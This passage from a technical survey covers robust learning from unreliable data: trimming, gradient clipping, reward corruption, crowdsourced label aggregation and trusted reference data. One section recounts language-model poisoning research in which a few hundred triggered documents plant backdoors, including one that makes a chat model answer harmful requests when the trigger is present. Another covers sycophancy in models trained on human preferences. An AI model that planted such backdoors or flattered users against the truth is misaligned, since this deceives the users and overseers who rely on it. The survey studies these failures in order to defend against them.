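One remedy is *nearest-neighbour mixing*, in which the server first replaces each machine's gradient with the average of the gradients most similar to it. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) gives κ/(8 + 9κ) as the share of bad machines below which this helps, where κ measures the quality of the averaging rule. This limit is less than one ninth for any κ. *LEAN* (2026), a method for machines with differing data, avoids the issue by assuming that every participant is honest.

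### Correct examples that fit badly

The same thing happens to rare examples in a single dataset. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 photographs have wrong labels, and another 200 are correctly labelled photographs of a rare species. Early in training, the model has hardly learned that species, so those 200 may have higher losses than many of the mislabelled photographs. A trainer who drops the worst-fitting 10% would then remove every photograph of the species and keep 200 mislabelled ones. Since the model never trains on the removed photographs, their losses stay high and the trainer drops them again in the next round.

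*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) shows this in practice. On DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images in seven classes, with 20% image-dependent label errors, co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled example of two minority classes early in training, and accuracy on both classes was zero. These examples had higher losses than most of the wrongly labelled ones, so co-teaching would still have discarded them with a better estimate of the error share. Overall accuracy can hide this failure because the two classes are small, so a trainer should check accuracy for each class.

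Clipping each example's gradient causes similar but less severe harm. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, reduced the digit 8 in MNIST to 500 examples and left about 6,000 of each other digit. At the start of training, the average gradient had length 12 for the 8s and less than 3 for the common digits. Clipping at 1 shrinks a gradient of length 12 to a twelfth of its size but one of length 3 only to a third, so the rare digit loses the most influence early in training, when the model has the most to learn about it.

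| Training | Accuracy on the rare digit 8 |
|---|---|
| No clipping or noise | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
| Noise only | 93% |
| Clipping and noise (DP-SGD) | 77% |

With both clipping and noise, accuracy on a common digit was still 98%. Clipping alone lowered accuracy on the rare digit by 4 points, and most of the drop came from combining it with noise, which easily overwhelms gradients that clipping has shortened. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also found that DP-SGD lowered accuracy more for darker-skinned faces, which made up 500 of the 30,000 training images, and for tweets in African-American English.

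Private training does not always harm small groups. In the same work, reptiles were a small class in a set of wildlife photographs, but the privately trained model still recognised them well. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports an experiment where private training lowered accuracy by 68 percentage points on a rare class and 7 on the common ones, but on two census datasets the minority did not always lose more. Gradient length may matter more than group size. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) cites earlier work that linked the harm to groups with longer gradients.

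### Reducing the harm to small groups

The simplest remedy is to trim within each class. In their classification experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues centred gradients and removed examples separately for each class, which improved the results. Examples from a rare class are then compared only with each other, so the class cannot be removed entirely. However, removing the same share from every class is wrong if some classes have more errors than others, as in the document collection where thousands of memos were labelled "letter". Trimming by class also does not protect a rare group within a class, such as one dialect among the positive tweets.

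*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) drops the examples with the highest losses as likely outliers, then gives extra weight to the remaining examples with the highest losses, since these may come from a neglected group. The method helps when correct examples fit fairly badly, but not when their losses are higher than those of the errors, as with the two lost classes in DermaMNIST. If the trainer trims too little, the method also gives extra weight to wrong labels.

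Loss at a single moment can't distinguish a hard example from a mislabeled one, so some methods track each example throughout training. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) uses changes in the model's confidence to recover correctly labeled examples that low-loss selection had rejected. The method found more of these examples without letting in more mislabeled ones, and the improvement was largest with one-directional and real-world label errors.

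In private training, the noise is proportional to the clipping threshold, so a lower threshold can help small groups even though it shortens their gradients more. *Privacy at a Price* (2024) found that, with a lower threshold, the accuracy gap between groups appeared only at stricter privacy settings. Without added noise, a lower threshold doesn't have this benefit, so a trainer who clips only to guard against bad data should expect lowering the threshold to harm rare groups more.

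## Why limiting updates does not show whether the data are true

Correct examples can fit a model badly, as the photographs of a rare species did, and damping barely reduces the updates from false examples that fit well. Zhang and colleagues use this point in a general argument about learners that never find out which of their data were reliable.

### The argument from hidden reliability

Zhang and colleagues treat each experience, such as a labelled example or a reward, as either faithful or systematically misleading. They assume that the learner never observes which kind it received, and that a misleading experience can look exactly like a rare faithful one. They also assume that the learner's beliefs affect its actions, which affect the data it receives next. For example, a robot that gets a falsely low reward the first time it bakes a cake may stop baking and so never collect the rewards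 that would correct the mistake.

The paper's Proposition 1 concerns learners that rely only on momentary signals such as loss, reward and gradient length. Under the three assumptions, such a learner can fail to tell reliable data from unreliable data. In some cases training settles stably on a systematically wrong belief, perhaps with high measured performance, and only outside information about reliability could correct it.

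The argument for this proposition is an intuition rather than a proof. Feedback can vary widely because the world is random, or vary little because it is wrong in the same way each time, and the size of an error does not show which is happening. Suppose one supplier's reports average 10, the true value, with a standard deviation of 3, while another's average 12 with a standard deviation of 1. The average squared error from the true value is 9 for the first supplier and 5 for the second. A trainer who ranked suppliers by this error would drop the first, even though only the first supplier's errors average out over many reports.

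The proposition claims only that such cases exist. Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy in which the learner estimates reliability from its own behaviour during training. This remedy cannot correct a false belief that only outside information can correct, so it can help only in other cases.

### Two worlds with the same data

Everitt and colleagues prove a closely related result for agents that learn from rewards between 0 and 1. Their proof pairs each possible world with another in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same.

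Take the house robot with the faulty sensor, and suppose it can spend its time in the shower or baking in the kitchen.

| Place | Observed reward | True reward, world A | True reward, world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In world A the sensor is wrong in the shower, and in world B it is wrong in the kitchen. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it spends a share f of its time in the shower, its average true reward is 0.8(1 − f) in world A and f + 0.2(1 − f) in world B. The best it could earn is 0.8 in world A and 1 in world B, so it falls short by 0.8f in world A and by 0.8(1 − f) in world B. These shortfalls add up to 0.8 whatever the robot does, so at least one is 0.4 or more.

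The same reasoning applies to any world and its mirror image. Everitt and colleagues call the shortfall *regret*. Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that if every reward function and every form of corruption is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

The theorem covers every policy, because a policy can only act on what the agent observes. In that respect it is stronger than Proposition 1. Clipping the updates does not help, and neither does studying how the agent's beliefs change, since those changes also depend only on the observed data. But the theorem makes the very broad assumption that any corruption is possible, and Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising because the observed reward then has no connection to the true one.

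Learning becomes possible again if the trainer can rule out some forms of corruption. Everitt and colleagues suggest assuming that the designers have made certain states safe and that at most a set number of the others are corrupt. They do not assume that observed rewards are always close to true ones, because this is false in both the shower and the boat race. They show that even under their stronger assumptions, an agent that allows for possible corruption and maximises its expected true reward can still do almost as badly as possible.

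The ten suppliers' reports can also fit two different true values. Suppose seven suppliers average 10 and three average 12. The true value may be 10, with three suppliers averaging 2 too high, or 12, with seven averaging 2 too low. The reports have the same distribution either way. A method that uses only the reports gives the same estimate in both cases, so its errors in the two cases add up to at least 2. To choose between them, the trainer has to assume something about the suppliers, for example that most of them are right.

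### Biased suppliers

Damping methods implicitly make that assumption. The table shows where several estimates settle when the true value is 10 and some suppliers report values 2 too high. It leaves out chance variation, which is a little over 0.1 for a hundred reports.

| Method | Three of ten suppliers biased | Seven of ten suppliers biased |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.60 | 11.40 |
| Huber loss, δ = 2 | 10.57 | 11.43 |
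| Trimmed mean, 10% from each end | 10.56 | 11.44 |
| Biweight, c = 5 | 10.54 | 11.46 |
| Median | 10.49 | 11.51 |

Every damping method moves the estimate from the mean towards the larger group. This helps slightly when three suppliers are biased and hurts by the same amount when seven are, so the median is the best choice in the first case and the worst in the second.

The differences are small because a bias of 2 is not extreme when honest reports have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation were 0.1, the two groups would not overlap, and the median would be 10.06 with three biased suppliers and 11.94 with seven. More precise reports bring the median closer to the majority's value, whether or not that value is right.

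Clipping the gradients doesn't remove the bias. Suppose the estimate is 10, three biased suppliers have sent thirty reports, and a typing error adds an extra report of 1,000. The mistyped report pulls the estimate upwards with a strength of 990, and the biased reports with a combined strength of about 60. If the trainer clips each gradient at 2, the mistyped report's pull falls to 2, but the biased reports still pull with a combined strength of about 48, because clipping affects only those above 12. A lower threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because it would also weaken the honest reports that pull the other way. At a very low threshold, every report pulls equally hard and the estimate settles at the median.

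A trainer whose choices affect which data arrive next can end up hiding the error. Suppose seven of ten suppliers are biased, and after each round the trainer stops buying from the supplier whose average is furthest from the overall mean. The mean starts at 11.4, with the honest suppliers 1.4 away and the biased ones only 0.6 away. Barring chance variation, the trainer drops the three honest suppliers first, and the mean rises to 11.56, then 11.75, then 12. The remaining suppliers all agree with the estimate, so the size of the errors does not reveal the bias.

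### When most of the data are bad

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, ask what a trainer can learn when good data may be a minority. They assume that a share α of the data comes from the distribution of interest, and they assume nothing about the rest. If α is one half or less, no method can in general give a single reliable answer, for the same reason that a breakdown point cannot exceed one half. They therefore use *list-decodable learning*, in which an algorithm returns at most m candidate answers, and at least one of them must be within a set distance of the truth.

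The list can be short because bad data either resemble the good data and shift the estimate only a little, or are very different and form separate groups. A dataset has room for only about 1/α groups as large as the good one. Suppose three suppliers report about 10, four report about 60 and three report about 90, and the trainer knows only that at least 30% of the reports are good. A list of 10, 60 and 90 must then contain a value close to the truth. The median is about 60, which is badly wrong if the true value is 10.

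Finding the groups is harder in a model with many parameters. Charikar and colleagues' algorithm gives every example its own copy of the parameters and fits all the copies together, requiring them to lie within one small ellipse. A bad example can affect the other copies only by changing the shape of the ellipse, and the algorithm removes examples that change it too much. For strongly convex problems, it then clusters the copies and repeats the process within each cluster, which leaves one candidate per cluster.

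When the task is to estimate a mean, and the good data have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, at least one candidate is within a constant times

σ × √(log(2/α)/α)

of the true mean. The square root is about 2.5 when 30% of the data are good and 5.5 when 10% are. The guarantee is therefore useful for groups that are far apart, but it cannot separate 10 from 12 when σ is 1. If at least 51% of the data are good, one candidate is enough.

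The trainer needs evidence from outside the doubtful data to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues expect that a number of verified data points proportional to log m is enough to choose among m candidates. If the candidates are 10, 60 and 90, one verified measurement with a standard deviation of 1 would be enough to identify the right one. If they are 10 and 12, one such measurement would be closer to the wrong candidate 16% of the time, and the average of four would be 2% of the time.

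More than one candidate may also be correct. Charikar and colleagues apply their method to mixtures of several populations by treating each population in turn as the good data and the others as bad. In the earlier example of adult and children's hospitals, each average is right for its own patients. The measurements alone do not show whether the smaller group of measurements comes from a different population or from faulty instruments.

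### Poisoning with a few hundred documents

An attacker can control a model's behaviour on rare inputs without supplying most of the training data. A *backdoor* is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary documents almost never contain the trigger, so they provide almost no evidence about what should follow it. Even if the attacker's documents are a tiny share of the dataset, they may be the only ones that contain the trigger.

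In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many documents such an attack takes. They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document began with text from an ordinary document, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words).

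The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The successfully poisoned models produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The larger models trained on proportionally more clean text, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour.

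These runs don't directly test damping, because Souly and colleagues do not report whether they clipped gradients and did not measure gradient lengths. Random tokens are very hard to predict, so the poisoned documents probably had unusually high losses, and a filter based on loss might have caught them.

Their other experiments used more ordinary text. In one, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on documents that switched from English to German after the trigger. In another, they fine-tuned a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on examples that answered harmful requests when the trigger was present. In these experiments too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Increasing the fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

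The Pythia runs kept the optimiser settings from the model's original training, but Souly and colleagues do not mention a clipping threshold for them either. The usual clipping of the batch-average gradient would probably do little against such an attack, because it doesn't reduce a poisoned document's share of the update. Clipping each document's gradient separately would limit the effect of any document with an unusually large gradient, but the poisoned documents would still all push the model in the same direction.

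The closest evidence on limiting updates comes from a test of learning rates. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model, on 1,000 examples, some of which taught it to answer in German after the trigger. When they reduced the learning rate to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90. Smaller updates made the attack harder but did not prevent it. Unlike clipping, a lower learning rate shrinks the updates from all examples by the same factor.

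They also found that when each batch contained more poisoned documents, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data before it learns the backdoor. If so, the attack depends on many consistent updates rather than a few large ones, and limiting the size of each update is a weak defence.

Ordinary performance tests would not reveal the backdoor. One poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean model on each of eight standard benchmarks. Further training on clean text weakened the backdoor slowly, while examples that directly contradicted it worked much faster. In the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, 50 to 100 German questions with English answers greatly reduced the attack's success. But Souly and colleagues could choose those examples because they knew what the backdoor did.

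Some poisoned examples have no gradient to clip at all, like the planted emails that SEVER missed in its first rounds.

### What damping can guarantee

Damping is still the right tool for random error. Suppose three of the ten suppliers are careless instead of biased, so that their reports average 10 but have a standard deviation of 10. The mean of the hundred reports then has a standard deviation of 0.55, and the median only 0.17. With seven careless suppliers, the figures are 0.84 and 0.34. The median stays accurate even then because careless errors fall on both sides of the true value, whereas the errors of a biased majority all fall on one side and shift the median.

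Damping also limits the harm that a minority of bad reports can do, whatever they contain. If the honest reports have a standard deviation of 1, one bad report in a hundred can move the median by about 0.01, ten by 0.14, thirty by 0.57 and forty-nine by 2.1. This limit is useful when a trainer has good reason to think that bad reports are rare. It is less reassuring when a source may be biased, because three suppliers that read only 2 too high shift the median by 0.49, most of the 0.57 maximum for thirty bad reports.

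Differentially private training gives a limit that does not depend on an honest majority. But under the bound that Ma, Zhu and Hsu proved, guaranteeing that 250 poisoned examples at most double the expected harm requires ε below about 0.0028. Training would then need so much noise that the model would probably learn little. The limit also applies to each training example separately. Anthropic points out that an attacker who can get one web page into the training data can make the page longer, and a long page may supply several examples.

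SEVER can find groups of small gradients that clipping would miss, but it still needs most of the data to be good. With seven biased suppliers, SEVER's average score would be about 3.0 for honest reports and 1.4 for biased ones, because the honest reports are further from the overall mean, so it would remove mostly honest reports.

Zhang and colleagues also overstate their case when they write that existing robust methods often share the premise that all experience should contribute to learning. Their own list includes co-teaching, which drops examples, and trimming and SEVER also reject data. All three methods select examples by comparing each one with the model or with the other examples. A narrower criticism does hold, because such comparisons cannot expose an error that most of the data share, as with the seven suppliers, or one that no other data contradict, as with a backdoor.

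## Comparing sources with one another

Damping methods don't use the names on the ten suppliers' reports. A trainer who uses the names can measure how often each supplier agrees with the others across many items. This credibility method needs no verified answers, but it requires assumptions about how the sources' errors are related.

### Voting with known accuracies

The simplest way to combine several labels for one item is a majority vote. This implicitly treats all labellers as independent and equally reliable, as Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, a review of the field.

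Suppose three labellers answer yes-or-no questions. A is right 90% of the time, B and C are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. On one question, A answers yes, while B and C answer no. If the truth is yes, this combination of answers has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If the truth is no, it has a probability of 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, yes is now four times as likely as no, so the majority is probably wrong.

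The same calculation can be done as a weighted vote, in which a labeller with accuracy p has weight log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds. A's weight is 2.20 and the other two have 0.41 each, so A wins by 2.20 to 0.81. Six labellers like B would be needed to outvote A. A simple majority of these three is right 79% of the time, and the weighted vote is right 90% of the time. A labeller who is right only 10% of the time has a weight of −2.20 and is as useful as A once the trainer knows to reverse the answers.

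### Dawid and Skene's method

Usually nobody knows the accuracies. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them from the labels alone. Their application was patient records, where the true answer is often unavailable. The method has four steps:

1. Guess the true label of each item, for example by majority vote.
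2. Compare each labeller's answers with these guesses. For every true class, estimate how often that labeller gives each possible label. Estimate how common each class is, too.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each class for each item. The probability of class k is proportional to the overall share of class k, multiplied by each labeller's estimated rate of giving the label they gave when the truth is k.
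4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing. An item with an 80% probability of being "yes" counts as 0.8 of a "yes" and 0.2 of a "no".

When A, B and C answer many questions, the majority vote agrees with A 82% of the time and with B and C 76% of the time each. These rates are the first estimates of the sources' accuracies, and with them B and C together still outvote A. The sixth estimates are about 0.77 for A and 0.64 for B and C, and from then on A outvotes the other two. Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as "slow but sure", and the estimates need several hundred more rounds to get close to the true values of 0.9 and 0.6.

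The labels contain enough information for this because better labellers agree with others more often. A agrees with B, and with C, on 58% of questions, but B and C agree with each other on only 52%. If errors are independent and equally likely for both answers, two labellers with accuracies a and b agree at a rate g, where

2g − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

For A, combining the equations for the three pairs gives (2a − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16/0.04 = 0.64. An accuracy of a = 0.9 satisfies this equation.

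The full method gives each labeller a separate error rate for every pair of classes, which helps when a labeller mistakes one class for another more often than the reverse. If a labeller recognises 95% of letters but also calls 40% of memos "letter", their "letter" label multiplies the odds that a document is a letter by only 2.4, while their "memo" label multiplies the odds that it is a memo by 12. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method for combining language models that have different systematic biases. With 16 document categories, however, the method must estimate 240 error rates for each labeller.

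Skene also took part in an early medical application. In *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments*, Wilson, Williams and colleagues (1980) asked ten anaesthetists to judge from data on 200 patients whether each patient was fit for surgery. The researchers estimated each patient's true category by maximum likelihood and placed each anaesthetist on a scale from optimism to pessimism. The scale measured distance from the consensus, so it could not have shown that all ten were too optimistic.

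### Why labellers must be better than chance

The equation for A has another solution, an accuracy of 0.1. B and C then have accuracies of 0.4, and every true "yes" becomes a "no". This solution predicts the same labels with the same probabilities, so even unlimited data cannot rule it out. With ten classes, there are about 3.6 million ways to rename the classes and adjust the error rates to match.

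The trainer therefore has to assume that labellers are mostly better than chance. Starting from a majority vote builds in this assumption, because the first guesses are then mostly right if the labellers are. Guarantees for voting need it as well. *Snorkel* (2017), which describes a system for combining many rough labelling rules, gives a limit for labellers who are equally accurate on both classes and err independently. If n labellers have an average accuracy a above one half, and each labels a random share p of the items, the error rate of a majority vote is at most

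e^(−2np²(a − ½)²)

With fifty labellers who label everything, the limit is 1.8% at an average accuracy of 70% and 37% at 60%.

The method can't determine the accuracies of two labellers without further information, because they have only one agreement rate and many pairs of accuracies fit it. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two labellers, both language models. It used 400 human labels to set the starting values and added a prior that favoured accurate labellers.

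### What is lost by merging the sources

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, ask more generally how much it helps to know which source supplied each example. In their setting, N sources each supply m examples from the same distribution. An adversary who knows the learning algorithm and all the data then replaces all the examples from a fraction α < 1/2 of the sources.

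They prove that learning to any accuracy is still possible if the class of models has *uniform convergence*, which means that as data accumulate, the average loss on the data approaches the true expected loss for all models in the class at once. A learning method can then achieve an expected loss as close as desired to that of the best model in the class, with a probability as close to 1 as desired, provided that every source supplies enough examples. This holds even if the number of sources stays fixed.

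A single dataset has no such guarantee if the adversary can alter a share α of its examples. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2002 result by Bshouty and colleagues for two-class problems that some model can solve perfectly. In the worst case, no learning method has more than a 50% chance of an error rate below 2α, however large the dataset. Suppose two rules disagree on 20% of inputs and an adversary can alter 10% of the examples. The adversary can flip half the labels on the disputed inputs, which makes the data support both rules equally.

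This adversary's ability to choose individual examples does not fully explain the difference. Konstantinov and colleagues also consider an adversary who controls only certain whole sources. They show that if the trainer merges all the sources, then for some data that a perfect model could classify, the error rate exceeds α/(8(1 − α)) with a probability of more than 1 in 20. With three of ten sources corrupted, this bound is 5.4%, and more data from each source does not lower it. The trainer needs to keep the sources separate to avoid this bound.

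One method selects trusted sources before any training. It measures the distance between two sources as the largest difference in average loss that any model in the class has on them. A source is trusted if that distance is below a threshold for at least half of the other sources, and the model is then trained on all the data from trusted sources. Honest sources grow closer together as they supply more data, so they all pass. A corrupted source passes only if it is close to at least one honest source, so it can do little harm.

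For the ten suppliers, this roughly amounts to comparing averages. If three suppliers report 2 too high, their averages over ten reports lie near 12 and the other seven averages lie near 10, each with a standard deviation of about 0.3. With a threshold of 1, each honest supplier usually has six close neighbours among the other nine, and each biased supplier has two. Dropping the three biased suppliers gives an estimate of 10.0, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The median of all hundred reports was about 10.49, and collecting more reports from the same suppliers would not improve it. If seven suppliers reported 2 too high, the method would keep those seven and drop the honest three.

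If the adversary's choice of sources does not depend on the data, the limit on this method's excess error has the same form as the one for Yin and colleagues' trimmed mean, with sources in place of machines. Unlike the trimmed mean, the method needs no estimate of α, and with no corrupted sources it learns about as fast as ordinary training on all the data. When α is small, an honest source learns more from the combined data than from its own, even though some of the other sources are malicious. If the share of corrupted sources stays fixed, the error can exceed α/(8m) with a probability of more than 1 in 20 however many sources are added, so each source must also supply more examples.

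These results concern the amount of data but not computing time, and searching all possible neural networks for the largest difference between two sources is impractical. The results also hold only if honest sources have the same distribution. In the earlier example of seven hospitals for adults and three for children, the method would reject the children's hospitals even though their measurements are correct.

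### Checking a reward from several places

In ordinary reinforcement learning, agents have a related problem because they learn a state's reward only while they are in that state. The house robot observes the shower's reward only in the shower, where its sensor fails, so nothing contradicts the false reading.

Everitt and colleagues study what happens when an agent can also learn about a state while it is in a different one. A person might occasionally evaluate a situation the agent is not in, or the agent might watch an expert choose where to go. The researchers assume that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives the information and, as before, that certain states are safe and at most q of the others are corrupt.

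Their Theorem 19 gives a condition for learning all the true rewards. The agent must be able to observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. If it can also travel between any two states, some exploration strategy finds every true reward in finite expected time. An observation from a safe state is always right. Among 2q + 1 observations, at most q are wrong, so at least q + 1 agree on the true reward and form a majority.

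If only one state is corrupt, three viewpoints are enough to identify the correct verdict. The robot could receive a verdict on the shower while in the kitchen, in the hall and in the shower itself, then accept the majority verdict, since at most one of the three could be false. Two viewpoints are enough if they agree, because their shared verdict could be wrong only if both were corrupt.

Once an agent that maximises its expected true reward can learn the true rewards, it eventually does almost as well as possible, instead of risking almost the worst result. The theorem mainly establishes a principle, because its proof has the agent explore at random. With 100 states, four actions and up to ten steps between states, the proof's limit on exploration time is about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps.

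Everitt and colleagues also note that if all states could be corrupt in a consistent way, the agent could not tell such a world from one with no corruption, the same obstacle as in their no-free-lunch theorem. Their assumption suits a faulty sensor, which fails in particular places. They say that a supervisor's misjudgements probably need different assumptions. A person who wrongly believes that robots belong in the shower will give the same verdict wherever the robot is.

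### Errors that sources share

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that once the true label is known, one labeller's answer gives no information about another's. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model useful but "a simplified version of reality". The method can fail badly when the assumption is false. Suppose C starts copying B's answers. B and C now agree on every question, and both agree with A on 58%. The agreement equations give accuracies of 100% for B and C and 58% for A, although B and C are still right only 60% of the time and A 90%.

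Labellers can share errors without copying, because some items mislead most people, as with the 240 or so CIFAR-10 images on which all three workers chose the same wrong label. One extension of the method, GLAD, allows for difficult items. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* describes it, the chance of a correct label is

1/(1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the labeller's ability and β is how easy the item is. For a capable labeller, this chance falls to one half as β falls to zero. If capable labellers are mostly wrong about an item, β has to be negative. But the labels for such an item look exactly like those for an easy item with the opposite answer, so the labels alone cannot reveal the mistake.

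Shared errors matter for chatbots because developers train them on human judgements of which answer is better. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement of such errors in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They use *sycophancy* to mean seeking human approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. They analysed 15,000 comparisons from the HH-RLHF dataset, using 23 features of the answers to predict which one people preferred. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, although people also tended to prefer truthful answers.

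In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions. For each, five crowdworkers chose between an answer that corrected the misconception and a persuasive one that endorsed it. The workers were not the users who held the misconception, and they could not look up the facts. They usually chose the correction, but less often for harder misconceptions. A preference model used to train the chatbot Claude 2 scored the false answer higher for 45% of the hardest ones.

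Adding raters helps only where most of them would be right. If each rater has a 60% chance of choosing the true answer, a majority of five independent raters chooses it 68% of the time. If a persuasive falsehood lowers each rater's chance to 40%, the majority chooses the true answer only 32% of the time, and adding more raters lowers this figure further.

More recent work finds similar limits when language models vote. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) cites a 2026 paper by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, which found that polling models does not consistently improve accuracy and can amplify misconceptions the models share.

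### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

A minority who know the right answer may also know that most people get it wrong. The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, makes use of this. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of people will give each answer. The score rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. In the version that Mytsyk and colleagues use, a respondent who gives answer k scores

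log(x_k/y_k) + Σ x_j log(p_j/x_j)

Here x_j is the actual share of respondents giving answer j, y_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer k, and p_j is the respondent's own prediction for answer j. The first term is positive if the answer is more common than predicted. The second term sums over all the answers and is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

Suppose 60% of people say that Sydney is the capital of Australia and 40% correctly say that it is not. Those who are wrong expect 85% of people to agree with them, while those who are right know that the mistake is common and expect 70% to make it.

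| Answer | Share of people | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | −0.27 | −0.18 | −0.45 |
| No | 40% | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.68 |

On average, people predicted that 79% would answer yes, but fewer did. The minority who correctly answered no score higher because their answer is more common than expected, although they would have lost a vote.

Prelec's theory is about whether people answer honestly, not whether their answers are true. Nobody can expect to gain by answering dishonestly if everyone else is honest, provided the group is large and its members start with the same beliefs and treat their own opinions as evidence about other people's. If everyone sincerely believes the same falsehood and expects others to agree, everyone scores zero.

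Mytsyk and colleagues used this score to train language models not to flatter users. They wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions, each with a user's opinion attached, and trained on 800 of them. For each question, the model generated 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of how many people would answer "true". These responses served as the group of respondents. Training made the responses with above-average scores more likely, without using the correct answers to the questions.

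On 100 test questions, adding the user's opinion changed the answers of SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, 23% of the time before training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without it fell by 2 points. Rewarding correct answers directly reduced the rate of changed answers to 5%. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples with correct answers reduced it to 1%, with about an eightieth of the computing power.

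The results were weaker on four other small models. Only Phi-3 showed a significant reduction on the same questions, and only when the prompt also asked for a prediction. The researchers had picked that version of Phi-3 by hand, using the correct answers, because the automatic rule selected one that always gave the same answer. In a separate test with five rounds of pressure from the user, all five models held their positions for longer on average, but the improvement was significant for only three. The researchers ran each experiment once.

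It is also unclear why the training works. Rewarding only surprisingly common answers made SmolLM3-3B give the same answer to everything. Rewarding only accurate predictions reduced flattery nearly as much as the full score, even though that part of the score does not depend on the answer. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest two explanations but did not test either.

For yes-or-no questions, a group of responses that all state the opposite of what the model believes scores as well as an honest group. Dawid and Skene's method has the same ambiguity, and here the trainer relies on the model being mostly honest at the start. The 64 responses also come from one model and share its misconceptions. Mytsyk and colleagues note that training a model with wrong beliefs this way would preserve its errors.

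## Checking sources against trusted data

When seven of the ten suppliers report 2 too high, comparing the suppliers with one another makes the three honest ones look like outliers. A trainer can avoid this mistake with *reference data*, a small set of examples that the trainer has verified. Suppose the trainer measures the quantity ten times with an unbiased instrument whose random error has a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the average of these measurements and the average of one supplier's ten reports has a standard deviation of 0.45, so a bias of 2 is easy to detect. If the trainer rejects every supplier whose average is more than 1 away from the reference average, an honest supplier has about a 3% chance of being rejected, and a biased one has about a 1% chance of being accepted. These chances don't depend on how many suppliers are biased.

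The trainer could also ignore the suppliers and use only the ten measurements, which give an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.32. Adding the thirty honest reports would halve this to 0.16. The difficulty is getting that gain from the suppliers' doubtful data without also letting its errors into the estimate.

### Weighting sources by discrepancy

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, give each source a weight instead of accepting or rejecting it. Their method has three steps:

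1. Measure the *discrepancy* between each source and the reference data. This is the same largest difference in average loss by which Konstantinov and colleagues compare two sources.
2. Choose the weights of the sources.
3. Train on all the data, with each source's average loss multiplied by its weight.

For yes-or-no labels, Konstantinov and Lampert compute the discrepancy by flipping the source's labels, adding the reference data and training a classifier on the mixture. If the source agrees with the reference data, its flipped labels contradict them and no classifier can fit both sets, so a classifier that does fit both shows that the source disagrees. The discrepancy is 1 minus the sum of the classifier's error rates on the two sets. They used linear classifiers. A network flexible enough to memorise both sets would give every source a discrepancy of 1, which would make the measure useless.

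In the second step, let d_i be the discrepancy of source i, m_i its number of examples and w_i its weight. The weights are at least zero, add up to 1 and minimise

Σ w_i d_i + λ√(Σ w_i²/m_i)

The first term favours sources that resemble the reference data, and the second favours spreading the weight over many examples, which reduces random error. Both terms come from a bound that Konstantinov and Lampert prove on the trained model's expected loss. The trainer uses cross-validation on the reference data to choose λ, which sets the balance between the two terms.

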